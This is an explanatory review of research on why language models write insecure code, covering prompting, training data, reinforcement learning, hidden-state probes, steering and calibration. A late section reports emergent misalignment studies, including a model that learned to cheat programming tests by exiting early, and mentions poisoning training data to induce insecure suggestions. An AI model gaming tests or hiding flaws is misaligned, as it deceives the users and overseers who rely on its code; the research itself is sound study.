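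Such reminders help some newer models much more. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models a similar reminder and ten attempts per task. On average, the share of tasks with a working solution stayed at 81%, while the share with a solution that was also secure rose from 49.7% to 61.9%. For Qwen3.6-27B, the second share rose from 71.4% to 87.4%, closing almost three quarters of the gap between the two, and the model didn't solve fewer tasks. The reminder did not help Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the six.

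So for a capable model on short tasks, much of the gap arises because nobody asked for secure code. The reminder helped less with larger programs. On BaxBench, where the model writes a complete backend, it raised Gemma 4 31B's rate of programs that both worked and were secure only from 33.8% to 37.3%. On CWEval, the same model's rate rose from 60.5% to 79.0%, although it had ten attempts there and only one on BaxBench.

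A general reminder can't supply a specific requirement that only the person asking knows. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, ran security tests on programs that 12 models had written for 899 tasks. The choice of task accounted for 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the choice of model for only 6%. Most of the models were fairly small, and the share due to the model would probably be higher with a wider range of skill. But some of the security tests enforce a limit that isn't in the prompt, and greater skill doesn't help a model guess it. On these tasks, even models that reviewed the finished code did badly.

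### Knowing about a risk without guarding against it

The reminder contains no information about security, so a model that improves after reading it must already have been able to write the safer code. Xu and colleagues tried to draw out more of this ability. They first had a model list the CWE weaknesses that a programmer might introduce in the task, then added each weakness's description and standard repairs from the official catalogue to the prompt. On CWEval, this raised the average share of tasks with a working and secure solution to 69.6%, compared with 61.9% for the plain reminder, while the share with a working solution, secure or not, fell from 80.8% to 78.9%.

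The relevance of the security text in the prompt mattered more than the amount. On another benchmark, CyberNative, Xu and colleagues counted 91.2% of programs as safe when the prompt listed relevant risks, but only 44.2% when it listed random ones. The figure was 88.0% when the prompt gave only the names and numbers of the relevant weaknesses, without advice on repairs. These scores are rougher than CWEval's because they come from a classifier that reads the code without running it. The classifier agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of generated programs, and it doesn't check whether the code works.

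However, the models that wrote the code did not supply all of this knowledge themselves. Gemma 4 31B, one of the two largest of the six models, wrote the lists for all of them. In a separate check, it named the exact weakness among its first three guesses for 58% of CWEval's tasks, while Gemma 3 4B did so for 9%. With the larger model's list, Gemma 3 4B solved 42.9% of the tasks securely, up from 30.3% with the reminder alone, so it could often avoid a weakness that it would not have thought of.

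Gemma 4 31B is the only model that worked from its own list, so it gives the clearest test of whether a model has knowledge it doesn't use. The reminder raised its score from 60.5% to 79.0%. Writing the list first added only 3.4 points more, or four tasks out of 119, and left five fewer tasks with any working solution. The reminder alone got this model to use most of the knowledge that either method could bring out.

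If models know about the flaws they write, they should also recognise them afterwards. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave five models 89 of their own flawed programs to review, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. But the test included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89.

Rahman and colleagues did account for false alarms, and their result is far less impressive. When they compared reviewers at a false-alarm rate of 12%, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 21% of the insecure working programs in a sample from six other models. It did better when comparing programs for the same task, picking a secure one 68% of the time, against 53% for a random choice. How well a model recognizes insecure programs therefore depends a great deal on how the question is asked.

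Models recognise a flaw more easily when they can see what the program does. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* that GPT-5.2 judged security correctly 61% of the time from source code and 88% of the time from a record of the program running under attack. They also had GPT-5.4 mini repair its own CWEval programs over five rounds. When a model read the code and reported possible flaws, func-sec@1 did not improve. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote attacks and ran them to see which succeeded, func-sec@1 rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. Hand-written rules helped judge the outcomes, but the model supplied both the attacks and the repairs.

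People find many ordinary bugs by running the program and seeing it fail. A coding agent usually gets this feedback too, because it runs the functional tests as it works. But it gets no such feedback about security flaws unless someone tells it to attack its own code.

A model can also identify the danger in advance and still fail to prevent it. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a function builds a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix that the user types. For the domain `example.com` and the prefix `shop`, it should return `https://shop.example.com`. But `#` ends the part of an address that names the computer to contact, so if an attacker types `evil.com#`, the result is `https://evil.com#.example.com`, which leads to the attacker's site.

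Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning included the fact that `#` and `?` make a prefix invalid, but the check it drafted covered only slashes and empty text. After a review that concluded the check was sufficient, the model output it unchanged. This looks like an ordinary slip, the same one a programmer makes by listing five special cases and handling four. Whether the mistake becomes a bug or a security flaw depends on which case is missing.

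Han and colleagues found more such failures in six reasoning models on two benchmarks. When a model's reasoning contained a word such as "secure" or "vulnerability", between 5.4% and 61.1% of the resulting programs were insecure, depending on the model and the benchmark. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the reasoning for secure programs was at least as likely to contain such a word as the reasoning for insecure ones. Thinking about security may help, but a model can use these words without considering the right danger.

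### Habits from the training data

Functional errors and security flaws differ in how confidently models write them. Rahman and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its own program, with lower probability meaning more uncertainty. Choosing the program with the least uncertainty helped them avoid code that didn't work, but was little help in avoiding insecure code. Given one secure and one insecure program, the model was more uncertain about the insecure one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On CWEval the figure was 47%.

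Models also repeat their security flaws. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other program the same model wrote for the same task at the same randomness setting was also insecure. Most programs had only two others in their group, which makes a complete match more likely by chance. But 37% of all working programs were insecure, so if flaws occurred independently, both of the others would be insecure only about 14% of the time (0.37²).

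A model that repeatedly and confidently writes the same flaw may have learned it as the normal way to do the task, likely from public code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an analysis of 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. We would expect shared habits because different companies' models learn from much of the same public code. The paper also describes an experiment in which a few specially written files in the training data steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions. This shows that insecure examples can cause insecure output, but not how much of today's insecure output comes from examples that nobody planted.

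Public code also contains ordinary bugs, and models presumably learn some of them. But when a program fails in normal use, people notice and tend to fix it or never publish it. A security flaw can stay in published code for years because the program still works. Models trained on this code may therefore learn to write working code more reliably than secure code, even if programmers make both kinds of mistake equally often.

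Blain and Noiseux offer a possible example. All seven models they tested wrote C code such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for *n* four-byte whole numbers, without first checking the size of *n*. If the program calculates the number of bytes using 32 bits and *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program then reserves room for one number but may write more than a billion. In a smaller experiment with five models, a prompt asking for secure code hardly changed how often they made this kind of mistake, and it reduced the overall share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

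Blain and Noiseux suspect the training data is the cause, because most C code on the internet lacks the check, but they did not test this. Their vulnerability rates may also be too high, because their tool assumes 32-bit sizes. Most computers now use 64-bit sizes, and on those an ordinary positive `int` is too small to cause this overflow. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes the tool.

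### Rewards for passing tests

After a model has learned from existing code, developers often train it further with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes many programs, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can depend only on whether a program passes its functional tests.

Suppose a model includes a security check in a share *s* of its programs. Programs with the check pass the tests with probability *c*, and programs without it pass with probability *a*. The average reward is then

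$$R=s\,c+(1-s)\,a=a+s\,(c-a).$$

If the check doesn't affect the tests, *c* equals *a*, so the reward gives no pressure to make the check more or less common. If the extra code sometimes breaks the program, so that *c* is 0.90 and *a* is 0.95, the reward falls as *s* rises, and training makes the check less common. Training makes the check more common only if leaving it out causes some tests to fail, for example because an out-of-bounds read crashes the program.

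Test-based rewards should therefore remove the security flaws that behave like ordinary bugs and leave the rest, as the case-by-case view predicts. Log injection fits this prediction, since models still write code vulnerable to it almost every time. But out-of-bounds reads have returned in newer models' code, which contradicts the prediction unless the training tests rarely included inputs that would expose them.

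The closest evidence concerns speed, which functional tests can also miss. In an experiment Kadam describes, 36.6% of a model's correct programs were slow after training that rewarded only correctness, compared with 15.0% when the reward also covered performance. Security may suffer in the same way, but this is still a guess. Only 15 of the 124 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality that the method being tested was not meant to improve, and none of the efficiency studies measured security.

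### The easiest way to write it

The same model can write a flaw in one programming language and avoid it in another. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared the languages in CWEval, combining the results of all 32 models. Among the weaknesses tested in all five languages, the largest difference was in tasks where the program must check a signed token, a short piece of text that a website uses to recognise a visitor. The token names the algorithm used to sign it, and the program should accept only the algorithm it expects. In these tasks, 73% of working Go programs and 71% of working C programs were insecure, compared with 4% of working Python programs.

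Nearly all the Python programs named an algorithm because Python's library won't decode a token without one, so the models did not need to know more about signatures in Python than in the other languages. The insecure programs in those languages verified the signature with the secret key but accepted any algorithm from the same family. An attacker would still need the key to forge a token, so this flaw is milder than leaving out the check altogether.

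In tasks that load settings from YAML, a text format, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, while none of the working JavaScript programs were. An unsafe YAML loader can run commands hidden in the file. The JavaScript loader is safe by default, but CWEval's Python prompt imports the unsafe loader, and most of the Python programs used it. The other 20% called the safe function instead, and all of them were secure.

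The order reversed for tasks that evaluate an expression such as `2*(3+4)`. Python has a built-in way to parse the expression without running it, and models usually used it. JavaScript has no such parser in its standard library, so models mostly used `eval`, which runs the user's input as code.

Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models follow the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers. Cross-site scripting is good evidence for this. To prevent it, a program has to *escape* the user's text, which means replacing the characters that a browser would treat as code. Python and Go can do this with a single call, but in C the programmer has to write the function. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always escaped the text in Python and Go, but all its working C programs were insecure. Its Python and Go programs show that it could recognize the danger, and it could easily have written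 the function in C.

Unpacking archives is a partial exception. In C and C++, the models copied an example from the prompt, which had no path check, and in Python they called the library's unpacking function without a filter. In Go, they had neither shortcut, so they had to write the loop themselves, and most of them added a check. A shortcut can therefore make code less secure than what the model would have written without it.

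The choice of programming language affects functional errors too. When Sternfeld and colleagues ran CWEval's original prompts on three open models, the models produced working code for 76% to 88% of the Python tasks but only 15% to 62% of the C tasks. C requires more care of every kind, which fits the view that security flaws are just ordinary bugs. But changing a library's default can nearly eliminate a security flaw without the model getting any better at programming, so differences in security needn't reflect differences in skill.

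### A typo in the prompt

Sternfeld and colleagues also tested whether tiny changes in wording affect security. They altered CWEval's prompts one token at a time by replacing one character, replacing three characters, or swapping the whole token for a similar one. They made six random variants of each kind, or 18 per token and about 1,800 to 2,600 for a typical prompt. The three models always output the most probable next token, so the same prompt nearly always gave the same program, and differences could be attributed to the altered token.

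Asked for the archive function, DeepSeek-Coder wrote the path check described earlier, which passed the security test despite its small fault. When a typo changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the same prompt, the model left out the check, although the word was only part of an instruction to return False if something went wrong.

In another task, a function had to list the files in a folder the user named. Qwen3-Coder originally passed the name to the listing program as a separate piece of data. After a typo turned "path" into "LotY", it pasted the name into a command line instead. An attacker could then type `tmp && echo hacked!` to make the computer run the second command too. Neither typo removed information a programmer would need to write the safe version.

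Typos often affected functionality as well as security. Overall, they did more harm than good to both, particularly in the middle of the prompt, where the task description usually appears. For most tokens, only a few of the 18 typo variants changed the result, so the exact typo often mattered as well as its position. Larger models were not always less sensitive to typos. In an additional test, gpt-oss 120B tended to be more sensitive than Qwen2.5-Coder 3B.

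Typos in the prompt changed whether the code worked more often than they changed its security while leaving it working. A typo can change security alone only if the model writes working code both with and without it, so the rarity of such changes doesn't show that security is more robust than functionality. CodeLlama, for example, wrote working C code for just 15% of the original prompts, so for the other 85% a typo couldn't change security alone.

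Some typos in the task description made the code safer. One task asked Qwen3-Coder to add a user's ID to a web address, and with the original description the model did so without checking the ID. Sternfeld and colleagues found that most changes to the words "user ID" in the description, or to the sample ID `aBc123`, led the model to add a check that the ID contained only letters and digits.

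## How models represent correctness and security internally

A model's hidden states are the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. They might contain one general measure of code quality, which would fit the just-bugs view, or separate measures of correctness and security.

A hidden state with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. An arrow from the average incorrect program to the average correct one gives a *direction* for correctness, and researchers can find a direction for security in the same way. If the model has a single representation of both, four things should be true:

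- Probes can read both properties from the hidden states.
- A probe trained only on correctness can also tell secure programs from insecure ones when all of the programs work.
- The directions for correctness and security are similar.
- Pushing the hidden states along either direction changes both properties.

Even if probes can read both correctness and security from a model's internal representations, this is only weak evidence that the model represents them as the same property. People can guess both age and height from one photograph, though the two are different. A probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the property. If insecure programs tend to be shorter, for example, the probe can succeed by measuring length. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that a flexible enough probe can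 memorise its training examples.

### Reading correctness

In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) had five open models write ten programs for each task in several benchmarks and ran the functional tests. They then trained a probe called OPENIA, a small neural network, to predict each program's test result from the hidden state at the last token of the answer.

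On new tasks from the same benchmarks, the probes were right 73% to 79% of the time. On a benchmark they had not seen in training, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69%. For two of the five models, always guessing that the code works would have been more accurate than the probes on this benchmark (79% versus 65% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, and 73% versus 56% for Magicoder). For the other three, the probes beat the best constant guess by 5 to 13 percentage points.

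The probes' accuracy was higher on tasks from real projects, at 75% to 86%, but always guessing "wrong" would have scored about the same, because 75% to 88% of those programs were wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues examined how much such results depend on details of the method. They used a simpler probe, which scores a program by how far its hidden state lies along the correctness direction. The probe had to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With the best settings for BigCodeBench, a benchmark whose tasks use common Python libraries, it picked correctly 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The same settings gave only 50% to 64% on the simpler HumanEval tasks. When they derived the direction from simple tasks generated by a language model, average accuracy on BigCodeBench was 22%, no better than guessing.

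They also suspected that correct and incorrect programs differed in too many irrelevant ways, such as style and variable names. So they made pairs that differed in a single fault, such as `a - b` in place of `a + b`. A direction derived from these pairs told an original BigCodeBench solution from a faulty copy 83.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But it picked the correct program from four independently written candidates only 19.6% of the time, partly because the model layer that worked best for the pairs was the wrong one for the candidates. A better layer raised the figure to 32.9%.

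Recognising a small fault in a known solution therefore seems to differ from judging whether an unfamiliar program is correct. If a correctness probe can fail on a different sort of ordinary bug, its failure on security flaws wouldn't show that they differ in kind from ordinary bugs. To show that, researchers would have to find that the probe transfers worse to security flaws than to other bugs.

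### Reading security

Sternfeld and colleagues trained the two probes introduced earlier on data from their typo experiments. From the end of the prompt, one probe predicts whether a program will work, and the other predicts whether it will both work and be secure. They trained a separate pair for each model, language and task. Since all the prompts in a group described the same task, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which tasks were easy.

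They measured success with the AUC (area under the curve). If a probe gives each program *x* a score *s*(*x*), then, apart from ties,

$$\text{AUC}=\Pr\,[\,s(x_{\text{good}})>s(x_{\text{bad}})\,],$$

where the good and the bad program are picked at random. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.70 for each of the three models, with no consistent difference between the two kinds of probe.

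That might suggest that security is as easy to read as correctness, but a program has to work to count as a success for either probe. Suppose that out of 100 programs, 50 work and are secure, 10 work but are insecure, and 40 don't work. A probe that recognises working code perfectly and knows nothing about security ranks every secure program above the 40 broken ones and ties with the 10 insecure ones. Its AUC for "works and is secure" is

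$$\frac{40\times 1+10\times 0.5}{50}=0.9.$$

So an AUC of 0.70 is possible without any information about security. This concern applies here because typos changed whether the code worked more often than they changed only its security.

Sternfeld and colleagues also divided the tasks by type of flaw. *Input-handling* flaws, such as path traversal and SQL injection, occur when a program doesn't check or clean user input. *Insecure defaults* are single bad choices, such as a weak encryption key or unsafe file permissions. The table shows the average AUC for each type.

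| | Works and is secure | Works |
|---|---|---|
| **Input-handling flaws** | 0.753 | 0.731 |
| **Insecure defaults** | 0.674 | 0.675 |

They explain the left-hand column by proposing that a model fixes a program's overall structure early, including whether it will contain a check, but sets a key length only when it reaches that point in the code. The exceptions fit this idea. Encrypting securely with AES takes several extra statements, and it had the highest AUC among the insecure defaults, at 0.761. Preventing XPath injection, in which an attacker's text changes a database-like search, only requires a different query string, and it had the lowest AUC in the input-handling group, at 0.640.

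But the right-hand column shows nearly the same pattern, although those probes were trained without security labels. The probes in the left-hand column may mostly be detecting functionality, or programs that handle input may vary more in structure, which would make everything about them easier to predict. The two columns also cover slightly different tasks, and Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the flaws by hand, so they think the division needs independent confirmation.

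In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) used a security label that doesn't require working code. Their probe, AutoProbe, learns which layers and tokens to rely on. They trained one version on functional test results and another on the verdicts of two static analysers, and tested each on benchmarks not used in its training. They also tried small classifiers given only the code's text, and used OpenAI's o4-mini to judge the code.

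| | Accuracy on function | Accuracy on security |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe on hidden states** | 63–71% | 82–91% |
| **Classifiers that see only the code** | 35–66% | 75–86% |
| **o4-mini reading the code** | 91–97% | 50–69% |

Static analysers search code for suspicious patterns, and a probe can predict their security labels by learning which patterns they flag. This may be why security looks much easier to read from hidden states than functional correctness does. Classifiers that see only the code do nearly as well as the probes. The labels' dependence on these patterns would also explain why o4-mini, which was excellent at judging functional correctness but had not been trained on what the analysers flag, often disagreed with the security labels.

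These studies show that hidden states contain some information about whether code works and whether an analyser will flag it. None of them tested whether a correctness probe predicts which working programs are secure. CWEval would be suitable for this test because it labels each program for both correctness and security, and it covers many types of flaw.

### Comparing the directions

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared the two directions themselves. They showed a model two versions of a program, labelled (A) and (B), and asked which it would choose. One pair contrasts the two ways of listing a folder's files described earlier, with the folder's name either pasted into a command line or passed as separate data. Wendlinger and colleagues added each answer to the prompt in turn and recorded the hidden state *h* both times.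 The average difference over many pairs is the security vector:

$$v_{\text{sec}}=\text{mean}\,(h_{\text{secure choice}}-h_{\text{insecure choice}})$$

They varied which version came first, so the vector doesn't just represent the letter A or B. About 50 pairs were enough for the vector to stabilize. They made a correctness vector in a similar way, using Python programs that they had added subtle bugs to.

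They compared vectors using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

| Model | Security in Python and in C++ | Security in Python and in Java | Security and correctness | Security and hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2** | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| **Llama 3.1** | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
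| **Code Llama** | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| **StarCoder2** | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.30 | not measured |
| **DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite** | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.44 | not measured |

The security vectors for different programming languages are very similar, so these models seem to represent something about security that doesn't depend on the language. The security and correctness vectors are much less similar. Two random vectors with 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.016 (1/√4096), positive or negative, so Llama 3.1's cosine of 0.02 is about what we would expect from unrelated vectors. DeepSeek's 0.44 is far above chance but still well below the similarity between languages.

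Taken at face value, this favours the separate-kind view for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and a partial overlap for the three models specialised in code, but a low similarity could also mean that the correctness vector is poor. If a model can't spot a subtle bug, its hidden states will hardly differ between the correct and the buggy choice. The average difference will then be mostly noise, which is nearly at right angles to any other vector. Code models should be better at spotting bugs, which might be why their vectors overlap more. Inserted bugs are also the type of contrast that transferred badly in Ribeiro and colleagues' BigCodeBench experiment, so a vector based on them may not represent correctness in general.

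The overlap that does exist may have little to do with code. Wendlinger and colleagues included a vector for hallucination (making things up) from earlier work on general language. In all three models where they could compare the vectors, security was more strongly related to *not* hallucinating than to correctness. Perhaps each vector partly reflects a general preference for good answers.

Among insecure programs, Llama 3.1's hidden states fell into rough clusters by type of flaw: unsafe evaluation of user input, unsafe loading of stored data, memory errors and missing input checks. A simple classifier distinguished the four types best in the middle layers, with an *F1 score* (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.72 at layer 14 of 32, compared with 0.41 at the first layer. But the clusters could reflect what the programs do rather than their flaws, because code that manages memory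 looks different from code that loads stored data even when both are secure.

The same caution applies to the paper's claim that models are "often aware" of flaws as they write them. Wendlinger and colleagues compared the hidden state at each token with the security vector. In their printed example, the best-matching tokens were in a function that stores passwords safely, and the worst-matching tokens were in a version that uses MD5, an outdated method. This could mean that the model represents the danger, or that the vector tracks words such as "MD5", which often appear in texts about bad security.

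### Pushing towards security and away from it

Reading a direction can't show whether the model uses it, so Wendlinger and colleagues also steered their models. At one middle layer, they added the security vector to the hidden state of every token,

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,v_{\text{sec}},$$

with α = 1 to push towards security and α = −1 to push away from it. They took the vector from Python pairs and used it for all languages.

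In one task, a web application had to record a stock order in a database. Llama 3.1 pasted the user's text into the database command when it was pushed away from security, which allows SQL injection. It passed the text separately when pushed towards security. But the two programs also differ in function. The insecure one inserts three values and the secure one inserts four. Neither names the columns, so at most one of them can work with any given table.

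The table shows the results on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 tasks in Python, C and C++ that uses functional tests and static analysers. The CVR is the share of working programs that are insecure, and can be calculated from the paper's scores for working code and for code that is both working and secure.

| Model | func@1: away, unsteered, towards | CVR: away, unsteered, towards |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2** | 52.2%, 52.9%, 53.1% | 39%, 38%, 34% |
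| **Llama 3.1** | 76.4%, 75.9%, 78.8% | 34%, 35%, 33% |
| **Mistral** | 73.0%, 73.2%, 76.5% | 49%, 40%, 36% |
| **DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite** | 80.6%, 80.3%, 84.4% | 41%, 34%, 29% |
| **Code Llama** | 66.2%, 68.1%, 65.7% | 35%, 38%, 27% |
| **StarCoder2** | 75.6%, 73.0%, 72.9% | 44%, 38%, 36% |

Pushing the models away from security gives the clearest evidence that code can become less secure without becoming less correct. Mistral's and DeepSeek's working programs became much less secure, but their code worked as often as before. StarCoder2's code became less secure and worked slightly more often. If the vector represented general code quality, a push that made code less secure should also have broken more of it.

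Pushing the models towards security lowered the CVR in all six, but the effect on how often their code worked varied. Three models wrote working code about 3 to 4 points more often, Code Llama did so 2.4 points less often, and the other two hardly changed. The similarity between a model's security and correctness vectors doesn't predict this effect. Llama 3.1 gained 2.9 points although its vectors were almost unrelated, while StarCoder2 gained nothing despite a similarity of 0.30.

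Wendlinger and colleagues repeated the push towards security with four of the models on CWEval, which attacks the programs instead of scanning them. The CVR fell by 4 to 9 points in every model, including a drop from 60% to 51% for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek and Mistral, which had written more working code on CodeGuard+, wrote slightly less on CWEval. Only Llama 3.1 wrote more working code on both benchmarks, so the gains in function look much less dependable than the gains in security.

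The effect changed when Wendlinger and colleagues increased α to as much as 3 in either direction. Llama 3.1 wrote less working code, but a larger share of the code that compiled counted as secure. This isn't evidence of better security, because code that does nothing is hard to attack.

Steering did not help with every flaw either. When Llama 3.1 was steered towards security on CodeGuard+'s log injection tasks, nearly all of its programs worked, but none was secure. Either the security vector contains little information about log injection, or steering of this strength isn't enough to overcome the model's tendency to introduce the flaw. This result fits the case-by-case view better than the idea of a single security skill.

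Wendlinger and colleagues steered only along the security vector. It would be just as useful to steer along a correctness vector and check how secure the working programs are.

### Whether stated confidence tracks security

A simpler way to study what a model represents about its code is to ask it. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. The models then stated, in separate answers, how likely each program was to work and to be secure.

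A model is well *calibrated* if, of the programs it gives an 80% chance of success, about 80% succeed. Siddiq and colleagues grouped the programs by stated confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its actual success rate, and averaged the differences. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0. The models' errors ranged from 0.42 to 0.78 for function and from 0.16 to 0.43 for security. The paper also contains a second, higher set of figures for security, but each model's error was still larger for function.

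The models were overconfident about both correctness and security, but to very different degrees. Their average confidence that their programs worked, calculated by adding average overconfidence to the actual success rate, was 91% to 97%. Their average confidence that the programs were secure was 24% to 60%, depending on the model and the set of figures. The two estimates clearly don't just reflect one overall impression of the code.

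Good calibration doesn't show that models can tell *which* programs are insecure. If 20% of a model's programs are secure and it gives every program a 20% chance of being secure, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell secure programs from insecure ones. The calibration figures are also hard to interpret because Siddiq and colleagues told the models to assume that the code worked, but counted broken programs as insecure. Leaving out the broken programs reduced the error for security by 31% to 39%, so a good part of it had come from code that didn't work.

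A second experiment suggests stated confidence depends heavily on the situation. The same three models wrote repairs for known vulnerabilities in real projects. Their repairs succeeded 7% to 16% of the time, about as rarely as the models had written secure code in the small tasks. But their average confidence in security was now around 80% to 86%. Being told to fix a vulnerability may have been enough to raise their confidence.

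Siddiq and colleagues suggest that models judge security better than function because many vulnerabilities are visible in the code, while a program may fail because of a missing library or some other detail of the computer it runs on. This difference in available evidence could produce the gap even if a model judged both properties in the same way.

### What training on insecure code does to other behaviour

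Security flaws might also differ from ordinary bugs in what a model learns from them about the code's author. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with an insecure program and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful aims or attitudes. For example, it said AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

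A model trained on secure programs for the same requests did not change in this way. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure programs when the user in the examples had asked for them for a computer security class. Since the insecure code was the same with or without that explanation, neither its quality nor its security can explain the difference. The change seems to depend on whether the assistant appears to be harming someone who trusts it.

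Later work supports this explanation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern in GPT-4o's hidden states that was normally active when the model processed text about morally dubious characters. Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, and steering against it made the model's answers less harmful. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got a stronger effect by training on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice than by training on insecure code. The effect is therefore not specific to security or even to programming.

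The most important comparison would be between one copy of a model trained on insecure programs and another trained on programs with ordinary bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early, again without any warning to the user. If only the insecure code changed the model's wider behaviour, that would be evidence that models treat security flaws as a special kind of mistake.

Two experiments come close to testing whether training on ordinary bugs can also make a model misaligned. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found that training models on flawed solutions to mathematics problems could make them express more malicious attitudes. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, for instance by making a program exit early so that the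 tests seemed to pass. The model became misaligned in other ways, although its code needn't have contained any security flaw. When they told the model during training that this cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment mostly disappeared.

So the effect doesn't require a security flaw. But cheating is deliberate, unlike an off-by-one error, and a wrong solution in mathematics is different from a buggy program. These experiments suggest that models distinguish apparent bad intent from honest error, which is not the same as distinguishing vulnerabilities from bugs.

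### Which of the four tests researchers have run

Several groups have read correctness or security from models' hidden states, though often with labels that mix the two or that come from static analysers. Wendlinger and colleagues compared the correctness and security directions in five fairly small models, but their correctness direction may be unreliable. They also steered models along the security direction, but not along the correctness one. None of the probing studies tested whether a probe trained only on correctness can pick out the secure programs among those that work.

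## Whether making generated code safer makes it work less well

Steering had no consistent effect on how often small models' code worked. On the just-bugs view, a model pushed towards secure code should write working code at least as often as before. Training is a stronger test of this prediction than steering because it can change a model much more.

### How SVEN and SafeCoder train for security

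Early results seemed to support this. In 2023, He and Vechev introduced SVEN, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a *prefix*, a short series of vectors that acts like extra tokens in front of the prompt. One prefix pushes the model towards secure code and another towards insecure code. SafeCoder, which the same two researchers published with colleagues in 2024, trains the model further through a small set of added weights. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeCoder's security data consisted of only 465 examples, covering 23 CWE types and six programming languages. The rest of its training data was general instruction-following examples.

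Both methods learn from secure and insecure programs, which often differ in only a few tokens. For example, two versions of the archive function might differ only in the two lines that check the path. If every token counted equally in training, those lines would hardly affect what the model learns. As Kadam explains, SVEN and SafeCoder therefore compute the training error only on the parts that changed.

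The developers measured security by running CodeQL on programs generated from security-sensitive prompts. They measured functionality on HumanEval and, for SafeCoder, also on MBPP. Peng and colleagues recount that in SafeCoder's own evaluation, CodeLlama-7B wrote much more secure code after the training without any loss of functionality. SVEN's functional scores also stayed fairly steady. The table shows the share of HumanEval tasks that three sizes of CodeGen, an early code model, solved on the first attempt.

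| Parameters | No prefix | Secure prefix | Insecure prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **350 million** | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| **2.7 billion** | 14.0% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| **6.1 billion** | 18.6% | 16.9% | 17.6% |

The insecure prefix also lowered the scores of the two larger models, so adding any prefix seems to cause part of the loss. With 100 attempts per task, the secure prefix changed the scores by at most 1.3 points.

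These evaluations tested function and security on different tasks, which is a problem because HumanEval's small puzzles rarely involve files, system commands or sensitive data. If training taught a model to leave out file operations altogether, its security score would rise and its HumanEval score would stay the same, even though its code could no longer unpack an archive.

### SafeCoder on tasks that test both

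Peng and colleagues designed CWEval partly to catch this problem. They tested CodeLlama-7B and the version that SafeCoder's developers had released, with these results:

| | CodeLlama-7B | With SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| **func@1** | 30.8% | 15.4% |
| **func-sec@1** | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| **Secure share of working programs** | 45% | 48% |
| **func@50** | 81.7% | 41.8% |
| **func-sec@50** | 58.4% | 24.2% |

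SafeCoder halved the share of programs that worked, and those that still worked were only slightly more likely to be secure. If the secure share of working programs had stayed at 45%, func-sec@1 would have fallen to 6.9%. The improvement in security therefore added about half a point, while the loss of working code subtracted about seven. The half point is uncertain, because the model may have solved different tasks with and without SafeCoder, and some tasks are easier to do securely.

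Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code. The results for 50 attempts fit this explanation. If a model's success rate on a task halved from 20% to 10%, it would still have a 99.5% chance of solving the task at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). So if the model had become generally less reliable, func@50 should have fallen much less than the single-attempt success rate. Instead, func@50 also fell by half, so on many tasks the success rate must have dropped to almost zero.

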